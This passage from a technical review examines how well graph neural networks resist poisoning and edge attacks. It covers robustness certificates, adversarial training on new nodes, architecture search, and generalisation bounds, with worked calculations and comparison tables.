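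Nobody knows how conservative these certificates are either. Edge changes that Meta-PGD computed on a GCN hardly affected the vote with 800 parts, but they were not designed to attack it. An adaptive attack would have to account for the hash function and hundreds of training runs, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues leave this open.

### Kernel certificates: following the training

Another way to certify against poisoning is to calculate how training would respond to every permitted change. For an ordinary network this is impractical, but the neural tangent kernel makes it possible for very wide ones. The kernel $K(u,v)$ measures how strongly training on node $u$ affects the prediction for node $v$. As a network becomes infinitely wide, the kernel stays fixed during training. With a suitable loss, the trained network is then equivalent to a support vector machine, which classifies a node by a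 weighted sum over the training nodes:

$$f(v) = \sum_{i \in V_L} \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(v,i)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and training determines the weights $\alpha_i$. The worst label flips are hard to find because retraining on the flipped labels changes these weights. With fixed weights, flipping one label would change the score by $2\alpha_i K(v,i)$, and finding the worst flips would be easy. To account for retraining, the certificate encodes the conditions for a fully trained model as constraints and combines them with the attacker's choices in one mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

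Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* for poisoned node features and for backdoors, where the attacker plants a pattern during training and uses it later. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) extended it to false labels in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. The label certificate is exact for infinitely wide networks, so a prediction without one is vulnerable, but for networks of ordinary width it is an approximation and not a proof.

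The cost rises quickly with the number of labels. According to Gosch, Chen and colleagues, the label certificate works for at most 100 to 200 training labels. They compared it with ST-GPA on a version of Cora-ML with only two classes:

| Method | 5% of labels changed | 10% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel certificate | 68.7% | 32.6% |
| ST-GPA | 66.5% | 36.2% |

The certified accuracies are close, and at 5% the standard deviation for ST-GPA was 17.8 points, so the test does not show which method is better. Neither would be much use against an attacker who could change a tenth of the labels, since random guessing between two classes is right about half the time. In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended the kernel certificate to image datasets, with some loss of accuracy, but did not apply it to graphs.

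### What the proofs say about architectures

Bojchevski and colleagues used smoothing to compare GCN, GAT and APPNP on Cora-ML and PubMed. GAT had the highest certified ratio when the attacker changed features, but the order reversed for edge changes, and APPNP was the most robust. No single ranking of architectures can therefore hold for every threat model, and a search that measures only stability under edge changes could select a design weak against feature changes.

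The result for edges agrees with Wu and colleagues' tests, in which APPNP often resisted attacks better than a GCN or GAT. This agreement between certificates and attacks is encouraging but not conclusive, because Wu and colleagues tested poisoning, while smoothing covers evasion and certifies a vote by models trained on noisy graphs.

Sabanayagam and colleagues used certificates against false labels to compare architectures on Karate Club, a small social network. In the worst case for one false label, SGC, which is a GCN without its inner nonlinearity, was significantly more robust than an ordinary GCN. But as noted earlier, SGC should be easy to attack through the edges. The example shows how much robustness depends on the type of attack, although one tiny graph is weak evidence for a general rule.

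Voting certificates are less informative about architecture. Li and Wang found that a six-layer network with skip connections had two points higher certified accuracy than a three-layer GCN on PubMed, which they attribute to better predictions on the subgraphs. ST-GPA improved a GCN, GAT and APPNP by similar amounts. In both methods the robustness comes from the splitting, and the architecture matters mainly because it affects accuracy.

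### Could a certificate guide the search?

Instead of combining validation accuracy with G-RNA's metric $R$, a search could use certified accuracy. With $C_b(\alpha)$ for the certified accuracy of design $\alpha$ at budget $b$, the area measure from the adaptive tests would give the objective

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha \in \mathcal{S}} \int_0^{b_0} \big(C_b(\alpha) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

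where $b_0$ is the budget at which the design's certified accuracy falls to that of the MLP. Unlike $R$, this objective would not reward a design for giving every node the same class or for halving its final scores. It would also make $\lambda$ unnecessary, though the search would still have to decide which budgets to include.

The difficulty lies in finding a suitable certificate. G-RNA evaluates each candidate with six runs of the network.

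| Certificate | Changes covered | What the guarantee applies to | Work per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation | Features, after training | The GCN itself | About one run per class |
| Smoothing | Edges and features, after training | A vote over random graphs | Up to a million runs |
| AGNNCert | Edges, nodes and other nodes' features, after training | A vote over subgraphs | One run per subgraph |
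| ST-GPA | Edges or labels, before training | A vote between trained models | 80 to 800 trained models |
| Kernel | Features or labels, before training | An infinitely wide network | A mixed-integer program |

Convex relaxation is fast enough, but it covers the wrong changes, and it would need new bounds for attention weights, LSTMs and the other options in G-RNA's search space. With 60 subgraphs, AGNNCert needs only about ten times as many runs as $R$. But most nodes have so few links that its vote depends only on their features, so the search would in effect look for the best classifier that ignores the graph's structure.

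Smoothing is the most practical choice because it works with every design in the search space. Li and Wang measured 0.01 seconds per run for a GCN on Cora-ML. At that speed, a million runs would take 2.8 hours per candidate, or nearly six days for one round of 50 candidates. But a search needs only a rough ranking, and a thousand runs would take ten seconds. If all of them gave the same class, that class's true share of the vote would be at least 99.5% with 99% confidence, which is enough to certify one added link in the earlier example. The supernet would have to train on noisy graphs, and the final design would need a new certificate after retraining because a proof for the shared weights does not apply to the new ones.

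Smoothing would probably select different architectures than $R$ does. The randomly added links in $R$ seem to favour Jaccard filtering, and noise that only deletes links would not. The filter could still strengthen the guarantee if it ran before the noise, because any added links it removed would have no effect and would not count towards the budget.

The certified budgets would also be far smaller than those in G-RNA's tests. Bahi writes that certified methods currently cover only restricted attack models and modest budgets. With noise that only deletes links, certifying ten additions anywhere in the graph would require deleting at least 93% of the edges, even if the model predicted the same class on every random graph. A model that works with so few edges makes little use of the graph. Adding random edges as well can raise the limit, but only for nodes where the vote is almost unanimous.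 Metattack made 1,357 changes to Cora at its largest budget, and no certificate of this kind would cover that many for a model that still makes good use of the edges.

The owner would also have to use the smoothed classifier, because the guarantee does not apply to a single run of the selected network. For a company that checks payments as they arrive, thousands of runs per decision could require more computation than the search.

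No architecture search for graph networks seems to have used a certified objective. Certifying a finished design would be much easier. At the same speed, smoothing G-RNA's Cora network with a million samples would take about three hours, plus the time to retrain it on noisy graphs. This would give a lower bound on the robustness of a smoothed version of that architecture, to compare with the upper bounds from attacks.

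## Does robustness carry over to new data and new tasks?

Most of the evidence so far comes from one graph at a time, with every node known before training. A payment company's data and tasks can change after training. Customers open new accounts every day, the company may expand into a country with a separate payment network, and fraudsters change their methods. The company may also want to predict which payments customers will dispute instead of which accounts are fraudulent. A defence could cope with new nodes and still fail on new graphs, new attacks or new tasks, so robustness to each kind of change needs its own evidence.

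Xie and colleagues write that existing defences do not guarantee performance on new data or tasks. They run G-RNA again for each dataset, which does not guarantee it either. This reuses the search procedure, but the architecture it finds may not carry over to other datasets. They tested the procedure on six graphs, always for node classification, but do not seem to have trained the architecture found for one graph on another.

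That test would take only 25 experiments, retraining each of the five architectures they list on each of the five graphs. If the design found on Cora did as well on PubMed as the one found on PubMed, one search would be enough for both. All five designs start with the same filter, so part of the architecture probably does transfer. But in Qin and colleagues' experiment with artificial graphs, designs found on graphs with informative links lost 38 points on graphs with less informative links, so the rest may not transfer.

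### Why memory works on old nodes

In a transductive test, as described earlier, a model can appear perfectly robust by storing the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues prove that this trick is also the best possible solution to the problem that adversarial training tries to solve. Let $E(f)$ be a model's error on the clean graph and $E_{\text{adv}}(f)$ its error on the worst graph within the budget. The attacker may choose to change nothing, so the second error is never smaller than the first. If $f^*$ has the lowest clean error of all models and $\tilde f^*$ is the same model with a stored copy of the graph, then for every model $f$

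$$E_{\text{adv}}(f) \ \ge\ E(f)\ \ge\ E(f^*)\ =\ E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f^*)$$

No amount of adversarial training can therefore beat the stored copy here.

The flaw had already affected published results. Xu and colleagues, who introduced projected gradient descent for graphs, had reported gains from adversarial training, but they combined it with self-training, in which the model also learns from an earlier model's predictions for the unlabelled nodes. In a transductive test, these predictions leak information about the clean graph. When Gosch and colleagues tested the two methods separately on a GCN for Cora, self-training produced most of the gain. Adversarial training added a little, and without self-training it could even make the model less robust. They list eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs, all of which used the transductive setting.

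### Adversarial training for new nodes

In inductive learning, where a stored copy does not help, the quantity to minimise is an average over the graphs that might arrive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(G',y')}\Big[\max_{\tilde G' \in \Phi(G')}\ \sum_{i \in I} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde G')_i \ne y'_i\big]\Big]$$

Here $G'$ is the later graph, $I$ is the set of new nodes, and $\Phi(G')$ contains every version of $G'$ within the attacker's budget. The definition also covers graphs whose old nodes change and completely new graphs, but Gosch and colleagues tested only graphs that grow. They removed 10% of the nodes before training and added them back for the test. They used 20 labelled nodes per class for training and another 20 per class for validation.

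They used a more flexible network than earlier studies, called GPRGNN. It first computes class scores $H$ from each node's own features with an MLP, then mixes the scores of nodes up to ten steps apart:

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k \hat{A}^k H\Big)$$

GPRGNN learns the weights $\gamma_k$, whereas a GCN or APPNP fixes them in advance. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, GPRGNN does not use the edges at all. Training can therefore adjust how much its predictions depend on the edges.

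The table shows accuracy when PR-BCD attacks the trained model directly. The budget is 25% of half the sum of the test nodes' degrees, or about 0.7 changes per test node on Cora-ML.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GPRGNN, attacked | GPRGNN with adversarial training, clean | GPRGNN with adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9% | 44.1% | 52.0% | 79.9% | 66.3% |
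| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 38.0% | 46.6% | 82.5% | 69.0% |
| CiteSeer | 72.0% | 38.0% | 45.9% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| PubMed | 77.4% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| WikiCS | 75.1% | 30.2% | 50.0% | 73.2% | 54.1% |
| Squirrel | 41.9% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 38.4% | 28.9% |

WikiCS and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages, and Squirrel is heterophilous. Adversarial training helped on all six graphs and lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy by at most two points. This is the best evidence that a defence can protect nodes absent from training, and the attack was adaptive.

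The gain also depended on the architecture. On CiteSeer, the same training raised a GCN's accuracy under attack by only 5.8 points, compared with 18.4 for GPRGNN. The Soft Median reached 52.6% there without adversarial training. G-RNA trains its candidates on the clean graph, so it would not measure how much each design gains from adversarial training.

Part of GPRGNN's robustness may come from making little use of the edges. When Gosch and colleagues trained it on the Karate Club network against an attacker with only a global budget, it learned to almost ignore the graph. On CiteSeer, the same kind of training produced weights $\gamma_k$ like those that other researchers had found for graphs with uninformative links. The main comparison on CiteSeer has no baseline that ignores the edges, so it is unclear how much they still contribute. Such a baseline should also be self-trained, since learning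 from the unlabelled nodes might make it much better than an ordinary MLP. On ogbn-arxiv, Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training doubled the number of changes the attacker needed to push GPRGNN's accuracy below an MLP's.

Their remedy for models that ignore the graph is to train against an attack called LR-BCD, which limits the changes at each node, usually to half its degree, as well as the total across the graph. After each gradient step, the attack goes through the proposed changes from largest to smallest and accepts one only if both nodes and the whole graph have budget left. On Karate Club, a GPRGNN trained this way was robust and still used the edges. On CiteSeer, a GPRGNN trained this way was 73.7% accurate on clean data and 70.1% accurate under LR-BCD with a 25% budget.

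However, the local limit is strict. It rounds down, so an attacker can't change any links of a node with one link and can change only one link of a node with two or three. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three links. A fraudster with a new account could easily make more than one payment, so the PR-BCD results may be more relevant to the payment company.

### Does the training carry over to another attack?

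Gosch and colleagues also tested each model against the attack it had not trained on. The table shows GPRGNN's accuracy on CiteSeer with a 25% budget.

| Trained against | Tested with LR-BCD | Tested with PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|
| LR-BCD | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| PR-BCD | 68.5% | 64.3% |

Training against a different attack from the one used in testing lowered the score by 1.6 points in one case and 3.4 in the other, so most of the protection carried over. But the two attacks are similar. LR-BCD is a version of PR-BCD with one extra restriction, and both use gradients to choose which edges to add or delete. The result does not cover attackers who edit features or open fake accounts.

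A better search for harmful edges may also lower the accuracies in both tables. *EvA* searches with an evolutionary algorithm instead of a gradient, because the gradient sometimes fails to measure how flipping an edge changes the loss, and flipping several edges together can have a different effect from flipping them one by one. This attack did more damage than earlier ones in both transductive and inductive tests.

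### Training on graphs with more energy

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, try to make adversarial training less dependent on one attack. Their method, AT-GSE, uses a property of attacked graphs that low-rank approximation also uses. With $\sigma_i$ for the $i$-th largest singular value of the adjacency matrix, they define the graph subspace energy as

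$$\text{GSE}(A) = \sum_{i=k_1+1}^{k_2}\sigma_i(A)$$

In the earlier example of two separate groups of ten nodes, one false link between the groups raises the energy of the third and fourth singular values from zero to about 1.8, while the sum of the first two stays at 20. Liu and colleagues found a similar increase in Cora and CiteSeer, and it grew with the attack budget.

Low-rank approximation would delete the small values. AT-GSE instead trains the network on graphs where they are larger:

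$$\min_\theta\ \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)}\ \Big[\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A',X),y\big) + c\,\text{GSE}(A')\Big]$$

The constant $c$ weights the energy. In practice, the algorithm takes a gradient step on the edges, adds a fixed amount to the singular values in the chosen range, discards the smallest ones and trains on the result. The published algorithm has no step that turns this matrix back into whole edges within the budget, so the network may train on graphs that no attacker could produce.

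Computing the singular values takes a lot of time and memory. The full method ran out of memory on PubMed, so Liu and colleagues used the Nyström approximation there, which estimates the matrix from a random sample of its columns. The table compares GPRGNN's accuracy on new nodes, with a 25% budget, after training with this version and after ordinary adversarial training. The ordinary training uses LR-BCD or PR-BCD, whichever did better.

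| Graph | Ordinary training, LR-BCD | AT-GSE, LR-BCD | Ordinary training, PR-BCD | AT-GSE, PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 69.6% | 73.2% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Cora-ML | 68.9% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| CiteSeer | 66.0% | 68.6% | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| PubMed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 64.5% | 66.3% |
| WikiCS | 61.9% | 61.5% | 63.4% | 61.5% |

The gains are large on the three small graphs and mostly disappear on the two larger ones. On WikiCS, ordinary training slightly outperformed Liu and colleagues' method, although they describe their method as consistently better.

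The accuracies under PR-BCD are also too high. PR-BCD can make any change that LR-BCD can, so with the same total budget a well-run PR-BCD attack should do at least as much damage. On the three small graphs it did less damage to AT-GSE, which means it missed harmful changes. The attack seems to have been weak in general, since an undefended GPRGNN on Cora kept 65.6% accuracy here, compared with 52.0% in the tests by Gosch and colleagues.

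Liu and colleagues also report better accuracy on clean graphs, but they list an undefended GPRGNN on clean CiteSeer as 74.4% accurate in one table and 63.6% in another. AT-GSE reached 76.5%, so its gain is about 2 or 13 points, depending on which baseline figure is correct. They leave a theoretical explanation of why the energy should predict robustness to future work.

In one of their simpler experiments, they generated random changes to the graph, kept the version with the highest energy and trained on that. On Cora, GPRGNN trained this way was 70.3% accurate under PR-BCD, compared with 67.6% after ordinary adversarial training. This could be useful for architecture search, because choosing the random graphs with the most energy in G-RNA would make the test of each candidate harder and take little computation.

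### The price of choosing among many designs

None of the experiments on new nodes involved an architecture search. A search adds a risk of its own, because the design with the best validation score may owe its score partly to luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from its true value. Applied to every candidate at once, a step called a union bound, it gives a limit that holds for whichever design the search picks:

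$$\text{true accuracy} \ \ge\ \text{validation accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$M$ is the number of candidates, $n$ is the number of validation nodes, and the statement holds with probability $1-\delta$. G-RNA has 270 million candidates and Cora has 271 validation nodes, so at 95% confidence the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(270{,}000{,}000/0.05)}{2\times 271}} = \sqrt{\frac{22.4}{542}} \approx 0.20$$

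A design that scores 83% on the validation nodes is only guaranteed to be right about 63% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The gap would be 7 points for a single design chosen in advance and 13 points for the 320 designs in AutoGL's version. Adding validation nodes narrows the gap more than reducing the number of candidates does. On PubMed, which has about 1,970 validation nodes, the gap for the full search space is 7.5 points, and narrowing it to 2 points would take about 28,000 nodes.

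The calculation requires each candidate to be a fixed classifier before the validation labels are used. The supernet meets this condition because its weights stay frozen while the search scores designs, but the final design is retrained with new weights, so the calculation does not cover it. The limit is also pessimistic, because many of the designs make nearly the same predictions and chance therefore affects their validation scores in similar ways.

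The inequality also needs independent samples. Choosing validation nodes at random is enough to predict accuracy on the other nodes of the same graph, but not on accounts that arrive later or on another graph, because linked nodes share information and a model tends to be right or wrong about them together. If Cora's validation nodes formed groups of five that the model always got right or wrong together, there would be only 54 independent results, and the penalty would rise to 46 points.

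The accuracies that Xie and colleagues report are more reliable than this suggests. They measured them on the roughly 2,170 Cora nodes outside the training and validation sets, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error under three percentage points for a single design. That margin holds only if they did not use those nodes to choose $\lambda$ or the final settings, and it applies only to Cora. The inequality gives no similar limit for the robustness metric $R$, because it requires values within a fixed range and the divergence that $R$ averages can be arbitrarily large.

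### Bounds for new graphs

For completely new graphs, the main guarantees come from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. These guarantees apply to datasets of many separate graphs with one label each, such as molecules labeled toxic or harmless. Sun and Lin (2024) extended the theory to graphs under attack, as far as they know for the first time, in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*.

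They work with the robust margin, which is the smallest classification margin that an attacker can produce. Let $\hat R_\gamma$ be the share of the $m$ training graphs with a robust margin of at most $\gamma$, and $R_0$ the probability that an attacker can make the network misclassify a new graph. For a GCN, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_0 \le \hat R_\gamma + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\, l^2 h \ln(lh)\,\Phi + \ln(ml/\delta)}{\gamma^2 m}}\right), \qquad \Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{l}\|W_k\|^2\ \sum_{k=1}^{l}\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|^2}$$

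The network has $l$ layers of width $h$. $B$ is the largest length of any node's feature vector, and $\epsilon$ is how far the attacker may move a feature vector. For each weight matrix $W_k$, $\|W_k\|$ is the largest singular value and $\|W_k\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

The proof measures how much random noise the weights can tolerate:

1. Before training, choose a distribution over possible weights, centred on zero.
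2. After training, add random noise to the learned weights, which gives a second distribution centred on them.
3. Find a noise level at which the robust margins change only slightly at least half the time.
4. Use the divergence between the two distributions to limit the gap in error.

A network that tolerates a lot of noise can use wide distributions, which overlap more and so have a smaller divergence. Large weights amplify any change and so reduce the noise the network can tolerate, which is why their norms appear in $\Phi$.

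The attack affects the bound only through $B+\epsilon$. If features have length one and the attacker can move them by 0.1, the main term grows by 10%. Sun and Lin conclude that a network can generalise about as well under attack as without one if $\epsilon$ is smaller than the length of the features.

Edge changes do not appear in the gap between training graphs and new ones, because the largest singular value of a GCN's matrix $\hat A$ is at most one whatever the edges are. Edge attacks still do damage by raising $\hat R_\gamma$, the error on attacked training graphs. Earlier bounds for GCNs without an attacker grew with the highest degree in the graph. With three layers and a highest degree of 100, removing that dependence makes the bound about 100 times smaller.

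It is still far too large to be useful in practice. Take a GCN with two layers of width 64, $B=\gamma=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$, weight matrices with a largest singular value of one, and $\Phi=10$. With 1,000 training graphs, and leaving out the unknown constant and the small confidence term, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.21\times 4\times 64\times 4.85\times 10}{1{,}000}} \approx 3.9$$

An error rate cannot exceed one, so this is no restriction. Lowering the gap to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million graphs.

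Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tighten the argument in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*. Earlier proofs added equal noise to the weights in every direction. But a network with $K$ classes has only $K$ outputs, so for a given input, most small changes to the weights have almost no effect on the scores. Liang and colleagues allow more noise in the directions that matter less, which replaces the width $h$ in the leading term with $K$. Their result also covers a wider family of message-passing networks. In the example, with two classes and nothing else changed, the gap would fall from 3.9 to about 0.7, which is below one but still a weak guarantee.

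In principle, the bound could also cover an architecture chosen by search. Choosing among 270 million architectures would add $\ln(270{,}000{,}000)\approx 19$ to the confidence term. This is negligible because the bound for a single network is already very loose, with a main term of about 15,000. But the proofs cover only GCNs and one family of message-passing networks, not G-RNA's filters, attention weights or LSTMs.

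The theory also assumes that old and new graphs are independent samples from the same source. Cora is one citation graph and counts as a single sample, so the theory does not apply to the results for it. A payment network in another country probably comes from a different source, and a fraudster who learns from experience changes the source over time.

### Do rankings of architectures transfer?

The evidence is much better for image networks. In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained all 6,466 distinct architectures in a standard search space on three image datasets. They trained each network against projected gradient descent attacks with three random seeds, which took about 107,000 GPU hours in total. They published the results as a table called NAS-RobBench-201, so anyone can test a search method by looking up accuracies instead of training networks.

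Architectures that were robust on one dataset were mostly robust on the others. This suggests that one could search on a small dataset and use the resulting architecture on a larger one, so the architecture would carry over as well as the search procedure.

Changing the training method had a much larger effect. An earlier benchmark covered the same architectures with ordinary training. The table shows the rank correlation between the two benchmarks on CIFAR-10, where 1 means the architectures rank in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

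| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean and attacked accuracy, both with adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean and attacked accuracy, both with ordinary training | 0.322 |
| Attacked accuracy with adversarial training and with ordinary training | 0.382 |

With ordinary training, the most accurate architectures were often not the most robust. With adversarial training, the rankings by clean accuracy and by robustness were nearly the same, so searching for clean accuracy alone worked nearly as well as searching for robustness. The best search method found designs with an average accuracy under attack of 48.1% when optimizing for robustness and 47.8% when optimizing for clean accuracy. Random search reached about 47%, and the best design in the whole space reached 48.2%.

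If graphs behave the same way, G-RNA's metric may matter mainly because its candidates are trained in the ordinary way. An architecture it selects might also lose its advantage once all its competitors are trained against attacks. The most direct way to find out is to build a benchmark of this kind for GNNs, which nobody seems to have done. It would take less compute than the one for images, since a GCN trains on Cora in seconds. Even a benchmark limited to AutoGL's 320 designs on five graphs would show whether rankings transfer.

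Wu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for searched architectures, using the neural tangent kernel, the same tool as in the kernel certificates. They train on a mixture of clean and attacked examples, with a share $\beta$ of the loss on the attacked ones. The expected error on new clean data is then at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^2\, y^\top K_{\text{all}}^{-1}\, y}{N}}, \qquad K_{\text{all}} = (1-\beta)^2 K + \beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar K+\bar K^\top\big) + \beta^2 \hat K$$

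where $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of training examples and $y$ their labels. $K$ compares clean examples with each other, $\hat K$ compares attacked examples, and $\bar K$ compares one kind with the other. The error is small when examples with the same label look alike to the network. For the error under attack, the formula is the same except that the attack applies once more throughout, so clean examples become attacked ones and attacked examples become twice attacked.

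The kernel depends on the architecture and can be computed before training, so a search could use it to score architectures quickly. On the image benchmark, kernels computed from attacked images predicted robustness better than those computed from clean images.

The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, and the search may vary their activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes. It does not cover GNNs. Kernels for GNNs exist, but the proof assumes that every training example is an independent sample and that the attacker changes one input at a time. On a graph, one false edge changes the input of many nodes. Wu and colleagues note that the kernel describes networks in a simplified regime that cannot fully explain why real ones succeed.

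### Shifts without an attacker

Several graph architecture searches try to handle new data, but they don't assume an attacker. GRACES builds a separate architecture for each input graph. CARNAS looks for the part of a graph that causes its label and fits the architecture to that part. NodeNAS adapts how individual nodes combine information from their neighbours. All three address distribution shift, where the data after training differ from the training data for ordinary reasons, such as larger molecules or a later year.

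This is closer to the company's expansion abroad than anything in G-RNA's experiments, but it is a different problem from an attack. A natural shift affects many nodes in a similar way and does not depend on the model, while an attacker chooses the few changes that hurt the model most. Adapting the architecture to the input could also give an attacker a new target, because someone who changes a few edges might be able to switch the network to a weaker design.

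### New tasks

Xie and colleagues write that their method can find the best robust GNN for different data and tasks, but they tested only node classification. The overall procedure would work for any task with a validation score, though its components are less general.

The Jaccard filter, which every listed design uses, relies on linked nodes having similar features. In a molecule, each node is an atom, and its features may record only its element, in which case atoms of different elements have a similarity of zero. In ethanol, the filter would then keep the bond between the two carbon atoms but delete the carbon-oxygen bond that makes the molecule an alcohol. A search for graph classification would need other masks and a choice of pooling method, which also affects robustness.

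Link prediction raises another difficulty because edges are both the model's input and what it predicts. A filter that deletes links between dissimilar nodes would teach the model that such links do not occur, so a company trying to predict unusual payments would lose the examples it needs most. The metric $R$ would also have to compare probabilities for pairs of nodes instead of class probabilities for single nodes.

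Even node classification changes when the nodes carry text instead of word counts, because an attacker can rewrite a document as well as add links to it, and the defender can choose between GNNs, language models and combinations of the two. In a 2025 benchmark on such text-attributed graphs, the ranking of methods depended on the model and on the type of attack. A search that scores its candidates only on random edge changes, as G-RNA does, would not show which of them could withstand rewritten text.
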